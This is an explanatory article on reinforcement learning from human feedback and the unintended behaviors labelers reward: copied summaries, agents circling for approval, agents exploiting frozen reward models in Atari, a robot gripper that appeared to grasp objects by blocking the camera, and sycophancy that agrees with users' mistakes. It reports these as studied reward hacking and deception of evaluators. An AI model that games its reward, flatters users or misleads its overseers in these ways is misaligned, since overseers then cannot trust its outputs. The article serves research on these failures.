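# Unintended behaviors rewarded by human labelers in reinforcement learning

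## How a model is trained on human judgments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues paid people to pick the best of several machine-written summaries and trained a language model to produce summaries like the chosen ones. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text.

That result came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward outputs that earn higher rewards. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so RLHF derives the reward from people's judgments. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes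 it as one of three methods that developers now combine to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The others are supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

A model trained on human judgments moves toward behavior the judges approve of, which may not be what its developers intended. Examples include copied sentences, padding, evasion, flattery and wrong answers that look right. Finding the cause of any of these requires knowing where in training people judge the model's outputs and where a second model judges in their place.

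### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given an input x, such as a news article, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible output y, such as a summary. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigns to the same output. Before training begins, π and ρ are identical.

Developers sample several outputs for each of many inputs and show them to labelers, who are people paid to judge outputs for training. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs at a time and asked for the best, so labelers could judge more outputs for each article they read. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed two in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Comparisons avoid most of the problems with numerical scores. An earlier version of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from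 one another, and their scores drifted as they got used to the policy's changing output.

People cannot judge everything the policy writes. In the 2019 project the policy produced about 2 million outputs per training run, against at most 60,000 human labels. The labels therefore serve to fit a second network, the reward model, which takes an input and an output and returns one number, r(x, y), as a prediction of how people would judge it. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a score. Fitting it means making this comparison loss as small as possible:

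loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σ_i exp r(x, y_i) ) ]

The y_i are the outputs shown to the labeler, y_b is the one the labeler picked, Σ_i sums over the outputs, and E is the average over all labeled comparisons. The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice, so the loss shrinks as the chosen outputs score higher relative to the rejected ones. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign.) With two outputs, the loss becomes the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, −log σ(r(x, y_b) − r(x, y_a)), where y_a is the rejected output and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts a difference in scores into a probability.

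This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The size of each difference corresponds to a predicted rate of preference. If people prefer one output to another 70% of the time, the best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The policy then trains against the reward model with no person involved. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well and lowers that of the rest. (Both OpenAI teams used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization, or PPO.) The score carries a deduction:

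R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

R is the penalized reward, and β is a positive number that developers choose to set the strength of the deduction. Suppose the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a particular summary. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the summary's score drops by 0.23. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm of this ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include it.

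The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a program that detects positive sentiment in place of human labelers, its text degenerated into strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

Once the policy has improved, developers can sample from it again, ask for new labels, refit the reward model and continue.

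### Offline, batched and live labels

How often people judge new outputs matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs. As the policy changes, its outputs can move outside that range, and the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data. It will score some of that text too highly, and training will push the policy toward producing more like it.

With offline labels, people judge outputs of the starting model before policy training begins. Developers fit the reward model once, and the policy trains against it to the end. This is the simplest arrangement, and only the KL penalty limits drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that offline labels did as well as labels gathered during training when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In summarization, offline labels did worse, and labelers preferred the policy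 trained on labels gathered during training about two times in three.

Live labels, often called online labels, are judgments of the policy's current outputs, collected while it trains. The 2019 system paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, kept at least 1,000 requests open with the labelers at all times, and refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit. This kept the reward model's examples close to what the policy was writing. But sampling, labeling and training depended on one another, so a bug in any part broke the whole run, and the team could often find a fault only by switching back to offline labels for a while. The labeling company might also identify a poor worker only after some of that worker's judgments had been used to train the reward model.

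After this experience Ziegler and colleagues recommended batched labels, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted them. With batched labels, developers collect a large round of judgments, hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains, and then collect another round on the new policy's outputs. They have time between rounds to check the labelers' work. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called their method "iterated online RLHF", but their labels were batched because they trained a new model in each round. The newer rounds gave the reward model many more examples of high-quality responses, which were scarce in the earlier data.

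Even with batching, the policy can drift within a round, and shorter rounds require more retraining. Commercial labeling also restricts the schedule. Lambert describes vendors who deliver data weekly over a contract of about six weeks, with a small contract costing roughly $500,000. Lambert adds that teams must have their whole training system ready before the first delivery, or the data will become outdated.

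*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) directly compares the three arrangements, using a language model of 9 billion parameters trained on up to 200,000 comparisons in groups of 64. The live version updated the policy and the reward model after every group, the batched version retrained after every 400 groups, and both did much better than the offline version. The best method used live labels and also selected which pairs to have labeled. It kept 100 variants of the reward model's final layers and picked the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. Earlier live methods had tended to collapse partway through a run, and adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this.

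The labels in that experiment, however, came from a larger reward model fitted beforehand to real human judgments, rather than directly from people. The same model also evaluated the finished policies. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a policy comes to satisfy a given labeler. Collecting labels more often does not show whether that labeler is right.

### Three rewards and two ways they part

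*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward". The true reward is what the developers want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward is what people approve in practice, when they have a deadline, know only part of what they need and tend to take shortcuts. The training reward is the score used to train the policy, usually the output of a reward model fitted to human judgments.

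In some cases labelers themselves prefer the unwanted behavior, so the human reward differs from the true one. For example, a hurried labeler who checks a summary by looking for its sentences in the article will tend to pick summaries that copy from the article. The reward model then correctly predicts the labeler's choices, and the policy learns to produce copied summaries. Fresher labels, more labels from the same people and a more accurate reward model would all reproduce this preference more faithfully.

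In other cases, only the reward model favors the behavior, and people would reject it if they saw it. Over-optimization means training so hard on a reward model that its scores rise while human preference for the outputs falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured this in summarization. Collecting labels live or in batches during training remedies the problem, because people see the bad outputs and mark them down before training goes much further.

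Wen and colleagues consider a policy that misleads people more harmful than one that exploits only the reward model, because people who recognize a bad output can refuse it. They also consider such a policy harder to produce. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, without feedback from the people who will evaluate it later, so it can mislead them only through weaknesses they share with the reward model. Shared weaknesses are quite plausible when the reward model learned from people whose habits resemble those of the later evaluators.

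Finding out whether the reward model alone is at fault requires new human judgments of the trained policy. Evaluators, who judge outputs only to measure a finished model, compare the policy's outputs with the starting model's under conditions like those of the original labeling. If the reward model's scores have risen but the evaluators do not prefer the new outputs, the reward model has failed to predict what people want. If the evaluators do prefer them, the reward model predicted their preferences well, and the fault is more likely to lie in the human judgments themselves.

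Checking whether evaluators approve flawed outputs requires better-informed judgments. These can come from experts with more time, from checking each claim in a summary against the source article, or from running a full set of tests on a program. If ordinary evaluators approve an output that fails the informed check, the fault lies in what people approve. Both sets of judgments need to cover the same outputs, since otherwise a difference in verdicts could reflect a difference in the material.

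Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it. If those labelers prefer the model's outputs, the model has learned to fit their judgments, including their quirks, but those judgments may not capture what the developers care about. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. They then checked the verdicts on answers against reference answers from readers with no time limit, and the verdicts on programs against suites of tests.

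### A worked example

Even with a perfect reward model, a trained policy can show a behavior almost all the time when people prefer it only moderately.

Suppose the starting model copies in 5% of its summaries, and labelers who see a copy beside an original summary choose the copy 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model learns exactly this and nothing else, so that every copy scores 0.85 more than every other summary. The policy that earns the highest average penalized reward then has a known form:

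π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each output's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Lambert derives the formula from the training objective, which is to maximize the average of r − β log(π/ρ). Dividing by −β shows that this is equivalent to minimizing the average of log(π/ρ) − r/β, which equals log(π / (ρ·exp(r/β))). Rescaling ρ·exp(r/β) to sum to 1 gives the distribution in the formula, so the average is the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus a constant that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is the distribution in the formula.

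If an ordinary summary scores 0 and a copy scores 0.847 (the unrounded gap), the factor for copies at β = 0.1 is exp(8.47), or about 4,780. Copies then have a weight of 0.05 × 4,780 = 239, against 0.95 for everything else, and make up 99.6% of the output. At β = 0.5 the factor is only 5.4, so copies have a weight of 0.27 and make up 22% of the output. The table adds some weaker preferences and a stronger penalty, all with a starting rate of 5%.

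| Labelers choose the copy | Reward gap | Copying at β = 1 | Copying at β = 0.5 | Copying at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.20 | 6% | 7% | 28% |
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 7% | 11% | 75% |
| 70% of the time | 0.85 | 11% | 22% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty does little to prevent a complete switch to copying. The switch makes copies 20 times as likely as before, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty deducts 0.30, while each copy adds 0.85 to the reward. At β = 0.5 the deduction would be 1.5, and the policy stops well short of copying every time. Copying can also become common from a low starting rate. If the starting model copied in one summary out of 2,000, the 70% preference would still raise the rate to 71% at β = 0.1.

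These preferences are invented, and the formula describes an idealized limit. In practice, how much labelers like a copy depends on the article and the alternative, reward models make errors, and training stops before reaching that limit. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies from a small model with the estimated optimum and found a significant gap after 2 million outputs, which longer training largely closed. The values of β they used for summarization, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, do not correspond to columns of the table, because they rescaled the reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. On that scale, a gap of 0.85 no longer corresponds to a 70% preference.

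Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that lets scores vary among copies and among other summaries. For any behavior that an output either shows or lacks, the best policy changes its rate by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's outputs that show the behavior, m₀ is the same average over those that lack it, and Z is the average over all outputs. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) The behavior becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, and one that the starting model never shows stays at zero. Averages of exponentials depend heavily on the highest values, so under strong optimization a few outputs with extreme scores can spread a behavior that scores worse on average. Under weak optimization the average scores decide, and there a majority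 of labelers' choices is no guarantee: a few comparisons that the behavior loses overwhelmingly can outweigh many that it wins narrowly.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the predicted direction of change on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For questions in which a user leaned toward a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

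## Before 2019: human judgments as reward in games and simulated robots

Before researchers trained language models on human judgments, they used such judgments to train agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions in a game or simulation. Most of the tasks came with a score, which researchers could hide from the agent during training and use afterward to check what it had learned. A similar check is much harder to get for a summary or answer written by a language model.

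### Approval at the keyboard

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) asked people to train agents with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their system, TAMER, fitted a model that predicted the trainer's response to each possible action, and the agent took the action with the best predicted response. Nine people taught it Tetris, and by the third game their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The methods that eventually played far better learned from the game's score, and they had learned almost nothing after 100 games.

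A TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next response, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already allows for later consequences when pressing a key. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards an agent can expect in the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 distant rewards count in full. Developers who write a reward by hand rarely set γ below 0.9.

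Combining human approval with a high discount factor γ can produce an agent that never finishes its task. Suppose an agent is in a corridor five steps from the exit, and the attempt ends when it gets out. The trainer gives +1 for each of the first four steps toward the exit and +10 for the last one. The trainer prefers to encourage, so backward steps get no reward. Walking straight out has a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + 10γ⁴. Stepping forward and back forever has a total of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²), which is larger when γ is close enough to 1.

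| Discount factor γ | Walking out | Stepping forward and back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 14 | no limit |

At γ = 0.99 the agent does better by staying in the corridor unless the reward for reaching the exit is at least about 50. At γ = 1 no exit reward is large enough. The trainer could solve the problem by giving −1 for each backward step, because a step forward and a step back would then cancel out. At γ = 0 the problem does not arise, since a forward step always earns more than a backward one.

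In 2012, Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They started with 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock between two hills to reach the top of one. Using a model of each person's approval, they trained new agents at various values of the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, all 19 agents failed completely, using up the 400-step limit without reaching the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 failed this way. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles. For 16 of the 19 models, every agent that failed completely earned more predicted approval per attempt than any agent that did not.

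Those trainers had taught agents that considered only the next response, and they might have pressed the keys differently for a more far-sighted agent. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent with a preset γ to cross a grid of 30 squares. Success again fell as γ rose. At the highest values of γ, most trainers adapted by giving more disapproval than approval. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

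In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) report that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear 10 lines per game.

A more accurate model of these trainers would have produced the same loops, even though the trainers did not prefer circling to finishing. They used the keys to comment on recent actions, and the experimental setup treated those comments as reward to accumulate. In the original grid task, reaching the goal ended the attempt and cut off further approval. When Knox and Stone instead sent the agent back to the start, where it could keep earning approval, γ = 0.99 gave the highest rate of full success. In the corridor example, this change would let the agent earn 14 every five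 steps by finishing, compared with about 2.5 for stepping back and forth.

The remedy did not always work. Agents that updated their value estimates mainly for squares near their current position did much worse, even when the task continued after the goal. Knox and Stone suspect that approval raised the estimated value of visited squares, while distant squares kept their initial value of zero.

### Comparing short clips

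Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced key presses with comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agents needed far more practice than a person could watch, thousands of hours for Atari games, so the team showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips. The contractors chose the clip in which better things happened, called a tie or said they could not tell. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment and added up the rewards over the clip. Contractors continued to compare new clips while the agent trained.

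People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, making 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On the robot tasks, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the real reward, but results on Atari were more mixed. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

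The method also worked on a task with no score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post published alongside the paper, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips and got a less elegant result.

### Removing the live labels

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. For this test, a program produced synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. Since these labels contained no human mistakes, any failure had to come from the reward model or the agent.

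Performance was poor. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the agent's play changing after the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play. Beginners at Pong often miss the ball and rarely score, which may be why the model did not learn the value of winning a point.

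Those reward models may have seen too little good play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated recorded games by an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons collected during training. The researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model had already learned from labels on both early and late play, so one might have expected the new agent to learn faster.

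The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with live labels in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overvalued. The labels were almost certainly synthetic here too, since the team chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels.

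The length of the clips helps explain the errors, because comparing two 1.7-second clips shows which one contained more reward but not when the reward occurred. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward models were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and that agents could exploit the mistimed rewards in some games. For instance, if a reward model gives credit just before a point is scored, an agent could return to that moment repeatedly without ever scoring.

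Live labels corrected such behavior once it became common in new clips. Scores still sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze the feedback. However, the labels in these tests came from the game score, which always showed when a clip was bad, whereas human labelers could not always tell.

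### People compared with the game score

In both projects the researchers repeated some experiments with human labelers in place of the program. Christiano and colleagues found human labels about as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse in most tasks, but better in two. Contractors judging a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the driving game Enduro, labelers rewarded any progress toward passing another car, while the score rose only when the agent completed a pass, which it seldom did by chance.

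Rewarding progress did not always help. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in the shooting game Beamrider. They worked about as well in most other games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character explores dangerous rooms, the labeler penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball drop, because play then restarted with an easy hit.

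Labelers also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage exploration. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

Some of the difference came from labeling mistakes. Judged by the game score, the human labelers chose the wrong clip in 5 to 10% of comparisons. The researchers added random errors to synthetic labels to test the effect. Error rates in that range made little difference in most games but made results much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. So mistakes explain part of the poor result there, as does the penalty for dying. For Breakout and Pong, the labelers' emphasis on hitting the ball is the more convincing explanation.

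These comparisons are rough because both teams did only one run per game for each number of human labels. The Atari score is also an imperfect measure of what people want. A person who dislikes seeing the character die is not necessarily wrong, although nobody was trying to teach the agent to stand still.

The agents that dropped the ball kept doing so even though labelers received new clips about every six hours throughout training. The design of the labeling task made the behavior hard to catch. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in a clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and Ibarz and colleagues gave similar instructions. A 1.7-second clip can show a clean hit without the deliberate miss that came before it, so a labeler following the instructions would approve of the hit. The endless rallies in Pong came instead from a reward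 model trained only on labels from early play. Labels on later play would have shown that scoring a point was better than continuing the rally.

### The grasp that was only an appearance

The clearest case of a behavior that labelers could not judge appears in OpenAI's 2017 post. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that from the labelers' viewpoint it seemed to be holding the object. The paper does not include this experiment. The post shows an animation of the behavior but does not report how many labels the team collected or how often the robot did this.

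OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators". The human reward no longer matched the true reward. Training can produce such a policy without any representation of the labelers or their beliefs. Some early movements would have happened to put the gripper in front of the object, and if labelers preferred those clips, training would have made the movement more common.

Live labels would not reliably fix this, because a new clip from the same camera would show the same apparent grasp and give labelers the same reason to approve it. In the three Atari games with frozen reward models, by contrast, the bad behavior was visible once new clips were compared. Knox and Stone had anticipated the difficulty in 2009, when they listed as future work tasks in which behavior is sometimes hidden from the trainer.

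OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which made it easy for labelers to tell whether the gripper was at the object or merely in front of it.

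## 2019: summarization models that learned to copy

Summaries have no equivalent of a game score, so researchers who want to know whether a trained policy summarizes well must ask people again or read the output themselves. Ziegler and colleagues did both in their 2019 project at OpenAI. Their hired labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to summaries written by people. When the researchers read the same kind of output, they found that it was mostly sentences copied from the source.

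### Four tasks and 60,000 labels

The team started with a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it on four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued an excerpt from a book in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" style. These tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons, after which labelers preferred the trained policy's continuations to GPT-2's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. Even here, the policy seems to have learned an easy way to write cheerfully. Seven of the nine cheerful continuations printed in the paper mention a smile, while none of GPT-2's nine do, although a smiling character is at least a fair reading of the instructions.

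The other two tasks were summarization. The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset consists of Reddit posts with summaries by their writers. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with the short highlights that the news sites published alongside them. In both, the human-written text serves as the reference summary. The main policy received the first 500 tokens of a post or article (a token is a word or part of one), followed by "TL;DR:", and generated up to 75 tokens. It never had access to the reference summaries.

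Labelers judged only summaries that had a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, and each summary was cut off at that break. During training, any summary without such a break received a fixed score of −1, so the policy had to write a short paragraph whether or not the post needed one. Reference summaries could be any length.

The data-labeling company Scale AI supplied the labelers, who picked the best of four summaries after learning the task from a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. The team trained separate policies with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 live labels, and one with 60,000 offline labels. The schedule for the live runs required at least this many labels before the nth output:

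l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training began, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the number of outputs in a run. Under this schedule, the system had collected 75% of the labels due during training by halfway through the run, and it collected only 6% in the last quarter. It refit the reward model 19 times, at equal steps in the label count, so only one or two refits fell in that last quarter. Each time, it restarted the reward model from GPT-2 and trained it for one pass over all the labels collected so far.

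For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised model by teaching GPT-2 to reproduce the reference summaries in each dataset's full training set. They also trained a combined policy by applying reinforcement learning with 60,000 labels to the supervised model. The simplest baseline was lead-3, which uses the source's first three sentences as the summary. To compare any two of these, they had three labelers from Scale AI choose between the summaries of 1,024 articles or posts, under the same instructions as in training, and used the majority's choice.

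### Whole sentences from the source

The main policy copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles. The combined policy copied 6% and 30%, respectively. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, gives corresponding figures for the other sources of summaries. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that stated only what the source supported.

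| Source of the summary | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined policy | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

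Thirty summaries is a small sample, so a result of 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 95%, and 8 out of 30 with a rate of about 14 to 44%. The main policy's advantage in accuracy is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

For example, a musician wrote on Reddit that Emma Blackery's songs are so moving that a few at a time are enough, and admitted to being jealous of her ability. The musician's own summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The main policy's summary begins "I am a musician myself, have been for many years now." It then copies the next three sentences of the post, dropping one adjective, and stops when it reaches its maximum length. The summary is accurate, but it omits the jealousy and the limit of a few songs, which take up most of the post.

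The models that rephrased were less accurate. The supervised model wrote "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why", which merged two unrelated statements. In the post, the writer was jealous of Blackery's ability and had no clue why the music was so moving. The combined policy wrote that the writer wished to listen to the music all the time, which contradicts the post. Ziegler and colleagues often found such errors, including names swapped between people.

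The main policy was selective about copying openings. Its Emma summary skips the post's first paragraph, a remark about where the writer had meant to publish it. Across the dataset, 28% of the policy's summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or a similar word. For news articles, the rate fell from 78% to 1.4% when a colon appeared in the first three words, as in a headline-like tag. The policy may not have learned this selectivity from the labels, because GPT-2 already avoided such openings before training. The researchers say they cannot show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copies.

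A good summary needs many of the source's own words, so other researchers had built summarization systems with special parts for copying names and phrases, though these systems were also meant to rephrase. GPT-2 had no such part, and the main policy's copying came entirely from the labels and the training.

It is less clear why the combined policy copied so much less. On news articles it started from a model that already copied 16% of its sentences, twice GPT-2's rate, which should have made copying spread more easily. Its labelers preferred the main policy's summaries to its own 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, so different tastes don't explain the gap either. The combined policy therefore fell well short of what labelers would have rewarded, and the model it started from must be part of the reason.

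### What the labelers preferred

| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy chosen over human references | 96% | 84% |
| Main policy chosen over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Lead-3 chosen over main policy | 55% | 60% |
| Lead-3 chosen over human references | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 chosen over supervised model | 97% | 89% |

Labelers strongly preferred summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgments to reference summaries written by people, and they liked the first three sentences of the article even more. Ziegler and colleagues called the model's win over the human references "worrisome". They read the references themselves and, according to OpenAI, found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

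ROUGE, an automatic measure that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with the reference, gave a third ranking. The combined policy came first on both datasets, and the main policy scored below even the supervised model. ROUGE cannot settle the disagreement, however, because it is a good measure only if the references are good, and the labelers did not think they were.

These new judgments strongly favored the copied summaries, so the reward model was probably not the main cause of the copying. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the labelers' choices, which can both be true.

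### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Under the written instructions, a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that did not appear in the text. For news articles there was another fault, quotations that did not match the article word for word. A copied sentence can hardly commit either fault, and no rule discouraged copying. (The researchers write that they also told labelers to penalize redundancy. The printed instructions do not mention it, though the example comparisons may have conveyed it.)

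Early in training, a labeler who followed these rules honestly would often have picked a copy. GPT-2's summaries were accurate about 20% of the time. Suppose one of four summaries is a copy, which makes it accurate, and each of the other three has a 20% chance of being accurate. The copy is then the only accurate option about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A labeler who chooses at random among the accurate summaries picks the copy in 74% of such comparisons, compared with 25% for one who chooses at random among all four. The worked example in the opening section shows how a preference about this strong can turn an occasional behavior into a nearly universal one.

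The same arithmetic may explain why the combined policy copied less on news articles. The supervised model was accurate in 19 of 30 cases there, so a copy usually competed with other accurate summaries, and the labeler in this example would pick it only 39% of the time. On Reddit, the supervised model was accurate in just 8 of 30 cases. The labeler would pick the copy in 67% of those comparisons, nearly as often as against GPT-2's summaries, so accuracy does not explain why the combined policy copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit.

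Accuracy also doesn't easily explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the human references. If the references were as accurate as the researchers thought, labelers who cared about accuracy had no reason to reject them. Yet lead-3 beat the references exactly as often as it beat the supervised model, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Rates this high could hide a difference between the two. Still, one would expect labelers who checked carefully to favor summaries by the people who wrote the posts over those of a model that was wrong in 22 cases out of 30.

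### Copying as a shortcut for the labeler

The other explanation is that labelers may have favored copied summaries because they were quicker to check. A labeler can see at a glance whether a sentence appears in the article, but checking a paraphrase means reading the article and comparing each claim with it. OpenAI suspects that labelers followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", and adds that they want to work as fast as they can.

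For GPT-2's summaries, this rule gives much the same answers as checking for accuracy, because copies were accurate and most other summaries were not. A labeler using it would have looked competent. But the rule also rejects accurate summaries written in new words, as good human references are, which would explain why the references lost so heavily.

The shortcut would have had the most influence early on. Once nearly every summary was a copy, labelers could no longer use it to choose among four outputs of the current policy. But to track progress, the researchers regularly sent labelers sets with two summaries from GPT-2 and two from the current policy, and they added the answers to the reward model's training data. In those sets, the shortcut would still have favored the current policy.

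Labelers cannot have judged summaries only by whether they were copied. Suppose they always picked a copied summary over one in new words and chose at random between two copies. Lead-3 always copies, and the main policy nearly always did too on news articles, so lead-3 should have won about 51% of the time there. On Reddit, where 29% of the main policy's sentences were not copied, lead-3 should have won about 65%. (These estimates treat the share of copied sentences as the share of copied summaries.) Lead-3 actually won 60% of the time on news and 55% on Reddit. News articles usually open with their main facts, while Reddit posts often open with greetings and background, so the labelers probably paid some attention to which sentences a summary contained.

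The references may also have been the worse summaries more often than the 2019 team believed. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found that labelers they had trained much more carefully also preferred lead-3 to the references on news articles. The average ratings were 6.23 out of 7 for lead-3 and 5.54 for the references. Much of the difference came from length, since lead-3 was about 50% longer. At equal length, its estimated score was 5.68.

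The researchers then read 143 of the comparisons. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference summary in 20 of them, while the reverse happened in only 7. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. News site highlights are written for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments in these cases were reasonable.

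Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying methods did poorly with trained labelers on Reddit posts. This suggests a fault in the 2019 labeling, but the posts were not comparable. Stiennon's team kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and removed low-quality material. A labeler in 2019 might have had to choose between seven words of deliberately broken English about Emma and a coherent paragraph by the same writer, and could have chosen the paragraph without taking a shortcut.

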